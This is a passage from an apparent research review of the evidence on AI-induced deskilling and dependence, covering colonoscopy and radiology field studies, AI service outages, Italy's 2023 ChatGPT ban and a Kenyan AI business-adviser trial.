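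### Whether ten minutes can show deskilling

The experiments show how well people work just after losing AI help. Critics are right that calling the result deskilling goes beyond the evidence, because deskilling is a lasting loss. People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and they acknowledge that the effect might be gone within hours.

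Short experiments can still show how a longer decline might begin. If workers miss a little practice each time they use AI, the effect could add up over a year. It might not, because people may get used to switching between working with and without AI, or get enough practice from the tasks they still do themselves. Multiplying a six-point gap by 250 working days would therefore not give a sensible estimate of a year's decline.

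Fan describes a longer 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which 120 students studied with or without unrestricted use of a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. The disruption of suddenly losing the chatbot is unlikely to explain a gap that long afterward. But the students were learning new material, so the result shows weaker learning rather than the loss of an existing skill.

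Fan also reports on 3.2 million interactions with a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could easily do for them. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones. The data cover a far longer period than any of the experiments, but nobody assigned the students to use ChatGPT, and other things changed over the same years.

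No experiment has taken people who are already good at a job, randomly assigned some of them to use AI for months, and tested everyone without it before, during and after. Field studies of doctors come closer than any laboratory session, but they don't assign AI use at random. Fan concludes that the evidence does not yet support a claim about the whole population in either direction.

### Hints compared with answers

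The Turkish experiment is the best evidence that hints do less harm than answers, because students were randomly assigned to get one or the other. But the tutor that gave hints also had the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes in its instructions, both written by teachers. Its help was therefore accurate, while the answers from ordinary chat were wrong about half the time.

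Accuracy is probably not the main reason for the difference. Bastani and colleagues found little sign that wrong answers misled students on the exam, and Liu's participants did worse on fractions even though their assistant had all the correct solutions. A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same accurate model and let only one get full answers from it.

Hints can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people practised algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Only those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with no help, although the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. No group received only answers, so the experiment does not show whether hints are better than answers.

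People can also learn from a system that doesn't withhold answers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 210 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay about it. Those allowed to use ordinary ChatGPT scored about six percentage points higher than the control group on a test taken without it, and their advantage was about as large a week later. They mostly used ChatGPT to explain difficult concepts, and only 16% used it to draft text. The ChatGPT group was also more likely to break the rules during the test, which may have inflated the gain somewhat.

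This result and the Turkish one may both be right. The undergraduates had a text to read, an essay to write and a test to prepare for, so an explanation was useful to them. The high school students had a list of problems, each with one correct answer that they could copy. An ordinary chatbot gives both explanations and answers, and the task and the user's motives affect which of them people ask for.

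Withholding too much help can also backfire. Fan describes a semester-long experiment with 329 students in which some received direct feedback on their work and others received only questions that prompted them to reflect. The odds that students revised their work were about three times higher with direct feedback. A beginner who is asked only "What could you improve here?" may not know enough to answer.

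For someone learning a skill, hints and explanations are probably a safer default than finished answers. The case is weaker for someone who already has the skill and is working to a deadline. An analyst who asks for last year's operating profit wants the figure, and would soon stop using a tool that replied with a hint about where to look. Skilled users could stay in practice by doing some of the work by hand, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators, but none of these experiments tested how much practice would be enough.

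## Field studies of doctors' skill before and after AI

Much of the evidence on whether AI deskills people who already know their job comes from colonoscopy. Doctors repeat the procedure many times, some now use AI for it, and clinics already record how often each doctor finds something.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The doctor looks for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

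The AI software draws a box around anything in the video that could be a polyp, and the doctor decides what to do about it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with such software and 36.7% without it. Results in routine practice are often less impressive. Zhou's own hospital tried the software for three months, saw no significant difference and stopped using it.

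### A fall at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres installed AI software in late 2021 for a trial in which it was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the installation with 648 from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the installation because doctors were still getting used to the software.

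The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean no change. With a starting rate of 28.4%, that interval corresponds to a fall of roughly 2 to 11 percentage points.

A commentary in the same journal, quoted in a media release on Scimex, called this the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that AI "might" reduce detection, and later described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

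In a less noticed result, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI in the months after it was introduced. That was higher than the 22.4% they found without AI in the same months, but lower than the 28.4% they found before they had AI. The result is hard to interpret. Either the doctors had got so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

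Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group may have become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

### Objections to the Polish study

The second explanation is a serious possibility. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The patients examined without AI in the second period were somewhat younger than those in the first (a median age of 59, compared with 62), and more of them were men (45%, compared with 38%). Younger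 people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences push the rate in opposite directions. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided ages only into under 60 and 60 or over. They also did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. Zhou thinks some difference between the two groups of patients probably remains after the adjustment.

The study also has no record of withdrawal times, which are how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. Doctors may therefore have missed polyps because they hurried, rather than because they had lost skill.

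Margondai and colleagues also relay the objection that two related measures did not fall significantly, as would be expected if the doctors had really lost skill. Both results are compatible with a loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. But that average varies more from patient to patient, so a fall of the same size is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of advanced adenomas found held steady, but these are often large, and an inattentive doctor would probably miss the small ones first.

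The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Nobody has offered a good reason why AI should affect women more. The women may have had an unusually good three months before AI arrived, in which case their rate would have dropped anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the two centres that started with the highest rates. Unusually high starting rates would explain why some rates fell more than others, but they don't as easily explain why the rate fell at all four centres.

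Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, which is closer to lower effort than to lost skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when polyp-marking software was on. A doctor who kept that habit on a day without AI could miss polyps they would still recognise if they looked at them.

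van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". On their account, doctors who can count on the software to spot polyps practise spotting less and turn their attention to other things, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. It is a reasonable idea, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

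### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and the other six had done more. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure tracks the adenoma detection rate fairly well, and doctors can record it without waiting for laboratory results.

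| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group changed significantly from before AI to after it.

The 36.3% mostly reflects who did the examinations, rather than a lasting gain. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If each doctor had done the same share of examinations as in the first phase, the group's final rate would have been about 30%. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors, gives an odds ratio of 1.03, or almost no change.

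That estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.34. The interval for the experienced doctors runs from 0.76 to 1.12. In both groups, the lower end would mean a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results appear to, because a four-point fall among experienced doctors would fit the intervals of both.

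The fixed order of the phases could also hide a decline. For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came about 17 months after the first on average. Doctors usually improve at that stage of their careers, so a group that only held steady may have lost some skill or missed some progress. Their patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with fewer polyps in this study. Both changes should have raised the rate, and the odds ratio of 1.03 does not adjust for them. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't show how much these doctors would have improved without it.

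The result for experienced doctors is less vulnerable to these problems, but their rate did not rise when the software was on, so they may have paid little attention to it. If so, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

### During AI use and after it

The Polish researchers measured doctors' unaided work during months when the doctors also used AI, while the Norwegian researchers measured it after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this could explain the different results, because doctors' dependence may be strongest while they still use the software and fade after they stop. If they are right, the Polish figure is the better guide to how doctors work when the software fails without warning, and the Norwegian figure is the better guide to how they work after a clinic stops using it.

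A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors at a centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. As in Poland, the study measured unaided work while AI was in use, but detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with detection rates of 25% or more kept improving in those rooms.

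Over three years, ordinary learning could hide a loss of skill, and the study took place at a single centre. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* finds the result reassuring but adds that the research team included developers of the software.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But a cancer is much harder to overlook than a tiny polyp, so it seems at least as likely that the two groups of patients differed in a way the researchers' matching did not account for. If so, comparisons of detection rates between the two kinds of room are less reliable than they look.

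### Trainees who learned with AI

Doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI may still learn to spot polyps well without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had trained with polyp-marking software and three who had trained without it at one centre in Poland. In the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor did without AI after training, the detection rate was 35.5% for those who had learned with AI and 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, which lie flat and are easier to miss (12.5% of examinations, compared with 7.1%).

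The difference is less secure than a sample of 6,000 patients suggests, because it comes from comparing three doctors with three others, who were not assigned at random. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With that much variation, one unusually good trainee could produce much of a five-point gap.

Still, the result is plausible. The software flags something and leaves the trainee to decide what it is, much like the tutor that gave hints in the Turkish school experiment. The researchers think that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly. The AI-trained group did take about a minute longer to withdraw the scope, although those times were missing for 38% of examinations.

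A small randomised study in radiology is consistent with this. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, reports that the study divided 12 trainee radiologists into three groups to learn to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had learned with AI averaged 52 points, those taught by an expert 54, and those who studied alone 38.

### Radiologists with the AI switched on

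Field evidence from radiology is plentiful, but it mostly describes how doctors perform with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked 389 radiologists over 12 years and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year after the hospital system introduced AI, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and disagreement then declined sharply. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have started deferring to it. Agreement rates don't show which happened, or how well the same radiologists would now read a scan alone.

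A 2026 experiment shows the danger of relying on AI to flag every cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists read a set of mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Of the cancers the AI missed, they caught 71% without it and 39% with it. Because they could find many of these cancers on their own, the drop reflects overreliance rather than lost skill. The test set contained only 14 such cases, but that was a far larger share than in everyday screening, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

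In ordinary screening, AI's help can outweigh such errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The trial did not test whether using AI made the radiologists worse at working without it. Sánchez considers the Polish colonoscopy result a signal that needs testing. In a related field, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, there is no direct evidence of deskilling among people who perform ultrasound scans.

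### What a decisive trial would need

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. This would address the problem of the fixed order in the Norwegian study. But if doctors do lose skill from using AI, the loss could carry over into their next period without it and make the two periods harder to compare.

A more reliable design would randomly assign experienced doctors either to use AI for a year or to continue without it. Both groups would do some examinations unaided before the year, at intervals during it, and for several months afterwards. Researchers could use the group without AI to measure how much rates drift for other reasons, such as a change in patients, and the later examinations to see whether any loss of skill lasts.

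The researchers would also have to randomly assign patients to doctors and days, and record withdrawal times and the size of every polyp. Having all the doctors search the same recorded examinations, with polyps at known places, would eliminate differences between patients. The real examinations would still be needed, because doctors may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 24%, it would need about 1,900 unaided examinations in each group at the point of comparison, even if all the doctors were equally good. Because doctors' skill varies, it would need more examinations than that, spread over many more doctors than the 13 in Norway or the 19 in Poland.

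A third group could use AI but switch it off for, say, one examination in ten. Bainbridge recommends regular practice of this kind, as do van de Sande and colleagues, and a trial could show whether one in ten is enough.

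## Outages and bans as natural experiments

A randomised trial of AI use among experienced workers would take a year or more, but outages already cut people off from AI help without warning. Researchers can treat an outage or a government ban as a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to them.

### What an outage can reveal

People who volunteer to give up AI for a diary study can pick a quiet week and prepare for it. An outage also affects people who are busy, unprepared or unwilling to stop using AI. Suppose a firm's analysts normally finish 20 reports a day but only 14 on days when their chatbot is down. The difference of six reports a day is an estimate of how much the analysts depend on the chatbot.

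That estimate can be wrong in several ways. The fault that stops the chatbot may also stop other tools. OpenAI (2026) traced a disruption of almost seven hours on 23 July 2026 to a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic into and out of one region. If the analysts' file storage used the same network, some of the six reports may be missing because the analysts couldn't reach their files, not because they lost the chatbot.

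When a chatbot becomes unavailable and some of its users switch to a rival, the overall drop in output understates how much they need AI of some kind. For example, if analysts' average output falls 30%, from ten reports to seven, but half of them switched and lost no time, the other half must have fallen from ten reports to four.

Outages also tend to come at particular times. Some happen because too many people use a service at once, so they come at busy times. Output during such an outage may look normal when it would otherwise have been unusually high. Researchers therefore compare output during an outage with output in the same hours on similar days.

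Finally, people may wait for the tool to come back. An analyst whose chatbot fails may answer emails until it returns, even if they could write the report without it. The work people do during a short outage may therefore greatly understate what they could do without the tool.

### How often AI services fail

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Wu merged duplicate reports, such as the 35 hourly notices that one Chinese company filed about a single outage. Companies that make AI models accounted for 3,085 of the incidents, and nearly all the rest were at cloud and other infrastructure providers, so the total is not a count of chatbot outages.

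Wu then picked out 709 disruptions at the AI companies that lasted between an hour and a day and affected services developers use. Anthropic had 303 of these, averaging just under three hours, and OpenAI had 175, averaging about five hours. Each company's disruptions added up to a little over 5% of the whole period. A disruption may affect only one model or some customers, so a typical user probably lost less time than that.

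Users seldom learn why a service failed, because 95% of the AI companies' status reports gave no root cause. When a cause was given for any of the 709 disruptions, it was most often a problem at a cloud supplier (27%), a change the company had made to its own system (20%) or too much demand (19%).

A different count suggests that disruption rose sharply in early 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by the network-measurement company Ookla of complaints that US users filed on the website Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which complaints about a service were more than ten times the usual daily number. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, it found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

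Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. Far fewer people used it in early 2025, and it drew almost no complaints then, which lowered the baseline Ookla used for later days. As Claude gained users, an outage of the same size would have produced more complaints and passed the threshold more easily. The other three services had 12 such days between them in early 2026, up from at most six a year earlier, which is much smaller than the increase in the headline figures.

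### Three chatbots on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at around the same time. The table gives the providers' explanations, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and the time of Anthropic's first notice, from IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

| Service | Disruption (UTC) | What the provider reported |
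|---|---|---|
| Claude | First notice 13:26, over by 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 to 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error in the first period |
| Grok | Up to about three and a half hours, around the same time | An outage at its Memphis data centre |

In *Global AI Blackout*, Tiwari (2026) reports over 35,000 US complaints about ChatGPT. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reproduces one of OpenAI's notices, which was open for almost two hours. In its updates, OpenAI told users that it was investigating, then that it had applied a fix, and then that the problem was over. None of the updates gave a cause or an expected wait time.

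*Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. The providers did not identify a common cause. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the failures could have been a coincidence or could have come from a shared dependency that nobody outside the companies can see.

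Whether outages are independent matters to anyone who keeps a second provider as a backup. Suppose each of two services is down for 5% of a 2,000-hour working year, or 100 hours. If their outages are independent, both will be down at the same time for about five hours. If a fifth of the first service's outage hours also affect the second, both will be down for 20. The backup is still well worth having, since it covers the other 80 hours, but it is four times as likely to be down when the user needs it. A single morning of simultaneous outages is a reason to doubt complete independence, but it isn't enough to estimate how often outages overlap.

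Chatbots from different companies may also run on the same cloud, and users leaving a failed service could overload the one they switch to. Someone who moved from Claude to ChatGPT at 13:26 on 3 September would have had about 77 minutes before ChatGPT's routing error began. For some people, another Claude model was a better choice. By 15:25, Anthropic was reporting that only two of the five affected models still had problems.

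A backup can also introduce errors. An analyst who has learned that one chatbot confuses this year's profit with last year's may not know what its replacement gets wrong. Trying the backup on a few finished reports before an outage helps, because there is still time to compare its answers with the originals.

### New trading programs stall while old ones run

Economists have used outages to study investors, as Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) did with ChatGPT outages in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* Market prices and trading volumes are hard to interpret, partly because many people and programs contribute to them. A drop in trading might mean that investors could not ask a chatbot about the news, that trading software had stopped, or that programmers could not finish new software. Wu wanted to distinguish between the last two explanations.

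Wu studied automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger) that can store and run programs as well as record payments. Some traders profit from small price differences between exchanges (arbitrage). Others carry out sandwich attacks, buying just before another person's order pushes up the price and selling just after. The ledger records when an operator releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could observe how outages affected both. The data covered almost 9,000 addresses, though one operator may use several.

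The analysis compared days with more and fewer hours of disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, allowing for the month and the day of the week. The table shows the estimated effect of an eight-hour outage on the number of operators releasing a new trading program, where 1 is normal.

| Day | Operators releasing programs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
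| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Wu suggests that an outage reduces releases on the same day by holding up programs in final testing, and again about two days later by holding up programs that were still being written. The rise on the third day fits this explanation, though it could be chance. If ten operators normally release a program each day, the estimates imply about 34 releases over the four days instead of 40. The rebound makes up only about a quarter of the shortfall, though some of the remaining work may have come out later.

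Meanwhile, programs already in operation traded as before. Arbitrage ran at 0.99 of its normal rate (interval 0.96 to 1.02) across all the AI companies' outage hours. These programs have to act within milliseconds, and a request to a language model takes seconds, so they could hardly query one before each trade.

The figure of 0.67 is a model's estimate for an eight-hour outage, not an average over observed ones, since most outages were shorter. In Wu's model, an outage of H hours multiplies the expected number of operators by e^(βH). The eight-hour estimate implies that β is about −0.05, so each hour of outage lowers the number by about 5%, and a three-hour outage lowers it to about 0.86 of normal. If people barely react to the first hour and give up after the fourth, this formula will be wrong for both short and long outages.

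Other checks mostly support the result. Adjusting for same-day cloud outages left it almost unchanged, at 0.66. Across all programs, most of which had nothing to do with trading, the number of operators making releases was 0.94 of normal, which could be chance. But a separate comparison of 159 outages with similar hours on other days gave 0.83 for trading programs, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.30, so it doesn't confirm the fall by itself. The ledger also doesn't record who uses AI, so Wu infers that these operators do from the fall in their releases.

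One kind of live trading, liquidation, did decline during outages. In a liquidation, a trader repays part of a loan whose collateral has lost too much value and takes some of the collateral at a discount. Depending on the comparison, liquidations during outages were between about a quarter and a half of their usual number. They come in bursts when prices fall, and in some comparisons they were already low before the outages started, so AI dependence is an unlikely explanation. Wu could not find the actual cause and reports the result as unresolved.

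### Needing AI to build and needing it to run

Wu's operators seem to need AI to build their programs but not to run them. Similarly, an analyst might ask a chatbot to write a script that copies figures from company filings into a spreadsheet. The script runs without the chatbot, so it will work during an outage. If the analyst instead pastes each filing into the chatbot and asks for the figures, an outage will stop the work.

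Using AI to build a tool is therefore a good way to limit the harm from outages, but only as long as the tool keeps working. If a company changes the layout of its filings during an outage, an analyst who can't read the script can't repair it. Any mistake the chatbot made in the script will also affect every report until someone notices it, whether or not the chatbot is available. But a script does the same thing each time, so the analyst can test it on filings whose figures they already know.

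### Support agents who stayed fast

An outage can also show that people have learned from a tool. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers who answered written questions about a company's business software. An AI system built on GPT-3, an early language model, suggested replies that the workers could use, edit or ignore. They resolved 15% more problems per hour on average when they had the system.

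The system sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of chats in which it made no suggestion was normally 30% to 40%, but rose to almost 100% that morning. The researchers compared the length of chats during large outages with their length before the agents had the system.

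Chats were about 10% to 15% shorter when the system was working than before it was introduced, and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. The improvement during outages was small for agents who had used the system for only a month and larger for those who had used it for three months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that agents had learned from the suggestions.

Taken literally, the figures mean that experienced users worked faster when the system was broken, which is hard to believe. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates are noisy, because large outages were rare, and that customers may have brought easier problems on outage days. They also lacked data on whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so some of the shorter chats may have been worse. The pattern over time is better evidence of learning than the size of the gain, because an unusual mix of customers would not obviously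 favour agents who had used the system longer.

Agents who had followed many of the suggestions in their first month became faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. The researchers think agents learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. But agents chose how closely to follow the system, so the two groups may have differed from the start, as Liu's answer-seekers probably did.

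### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

An outage of a few hours is too short to show how people adapt to a longer loss. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians could not use it legally until 28 April. Two groups of researchers used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and collaborating on code. Both compared the change in Italy with the change in nearby countries over the same dates. For example, if activity fell by 10% in Italy and by 4% in the nearby countries, the researchers would attribute about six percentage points of the fall to the ban.

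*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) tracked more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. It found no clear effect on overall output. Among less experienced developers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the share who produced something on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from roughly 23%. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. There was weak evidence that experienced developers became slightly less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported bug or finishing a requested feature.

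Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise. If so, the beginners lost more time to these errors than they saved with its good answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky add that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite for beginners. The study tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks of the ban. Italian developers' output, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to other projects, fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among the rest.

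| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period after the ban began | Four working days | Four weeks of ban, four weeks after |
| Overall output | No clear change | Down 6.4% |
| Beginners | More output | Down 15.2% |
| Experienced developers | Slightly fewer issues closed | No significant change in output |

Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall in output over four days, which Bonabi and colleagues argue is too short a time to see the effects on software projects. That is a fair point about lasting effects, but it does not explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues' own weekly results show the largest fall in output, about 8%, in the first week, which includes those four days.

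The studies also used different comparison countries, measures of output and definitions of a beginner. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each developer did in a week. A beginner could be active on more days but save fewer changes in total. This difference in measurement may explain part of the conflict, but Kreitmeir and Raschky report a similar pattern when they count actions. The longer study is the better guide to the ban as a whole. Even the direction of the short-term effect on beginners remains uncertain.

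The two groups also disagree about what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky say the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give launch dates showing that neither was available in Europe until after their study ended. Both groups agree that developers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italian interest in software that hides a user's location jumped within days of the ban. If many developers got around the ban this way, the true effect of losing ChatGPT was larger than either study could measure.

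Even a perfect study of this ban would be weak evidence of what a similar ban would do now. ChatGPT was only four months old, so developers had had little time to become dependent on it, and it was far less capable than current programming tools.

### When learning remains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could test whether agents had learned from using AI because they had measurements from before the agents used it. For example, an agent might handle 20 chats a day before getting an AI system and 26 with it. If the agent handles 23 during an outage, they have kept about half the gain, and the rest depends on the system. If they handle 20, the system helped but taught them nothing that made them faster. If they handle 17, they are slower than before they had AI, perhaps because they have lost skill or because the sudden change disrupted their work.

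Wu's operators have no such starting point. The fall to 0.67 shows that their work depended on AI that day, but it doesn't show whether they had lost the skill to write the programs, never had it, or preferred to wait.

How much people learn probably depends on the kind of work they do. Half of the support agents' chats were about either payroll and taxes or account problems, so agents could often reuse a good reply they had learned. Agents also remained responsible for every message and followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, so they still got plenty of practice. But a developer who has AI write a whole program may never study how it works, and the next program may need different code. The laboratory experiments that took AI help away also suggest that people learn more from hints and explanations than from finished answers.

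These groups differ in so many other ways that the comparison can only suggest an explanation. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the result met only a looser standard of significance. They interpret the drop as developers learning fewer new skills. But a developer can have ChatGPT write a program in an unfamiliar language and learn almost none of it, so the drop may reflect lost access rather than lost learning. To test whether ChatGPT had taught developers anything, the researchers would have needed to check whether those who had started a new language with its help could keep using that language during the ban.

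## User skill and the adoption of AI tools: surveys, diaries and field trials

Outages and bans show more about how people cope with losing AI than about who adopts it and who gets good results from it. Adoption and results may both depend on skill, and skill at the task could have different effects from skill with AI. A weak writer has more to gain from a chatbot than a good writer does, but is less likely to notice that a draft is poor. A good writer who gives the chatbot vague instructions would notice the poor draft and might give up on the tool.

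### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. They gave a randomly chosen half of the owners a free GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide, which only one owner mentioned when describing later changes to the business. All the owners reported their revenue and profit three times before the trial, and 97% completed all four surveys in the two months after it began.

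The adviser had no detectable effect on average. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, reports that it made businesses that started in the lower half by performance do nearly 10% worse, while those in the upper half may have done over 15% better. The gain is less certain than the loss because its 95% interval in the 2024 paper just included zero. The difference between the two halves was statistically significant.

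The two halves used the adviser in much the same way.

| Owners with the adviser | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Asked at least one question | 88% | 84% |
| Average messages sent | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Average suggestions received | 21.5 | 25.6 |
| Effect on revenue and profit | Nearly 10% lower | Perhaps 15% higher |

Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was in the weaker or stronger half. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The advice was similar too, so the difference seems to lie in which advice the owners acted on. Among weaker businesses, 39% of owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes. The share was 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Owners of stronger businesses more often described changes that suited their own trade.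 One car wash introduced a detergent that customers wanted, and an internet café began renting out gaming accessories.

Discounts and advertising probably explain only part of the loss. If the only owners who lost money were the extra 12 in every 100 who tried them, each would have had to lose about two-thirds of their revenue and profit to lower the group's average by the 8% estimated in the 2024 paper. Other owners may have cut prices further than they otherwise would have, or spent time on changes that didn't help.

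Business performance is also only a rough measure of an owner's skill at the task. A shop may do well because it is on a busy street, and an owner with savings can afford to stock a new detergent. Judgment is a plausible explanation for the split, but the researchers did not test the owners' judgment directly.

Owners who had used ChatGPT before the trial did not visibly benefit more or less than the rest. This is weak evidence that skill with AI made no difference, because few owners had used ChatGPT and having tried it is a poor measure of how well someone uses it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool, which leaves only about 60 people who had both the adviser and some experience.

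### Why novices gain most in other trials

Otis and colleagues cite five earlier experiments in which AI helped the weakest performers most. One is the study of customer-support workers by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The others involved writing tasks such as press releases, advertisements and consulting memos.

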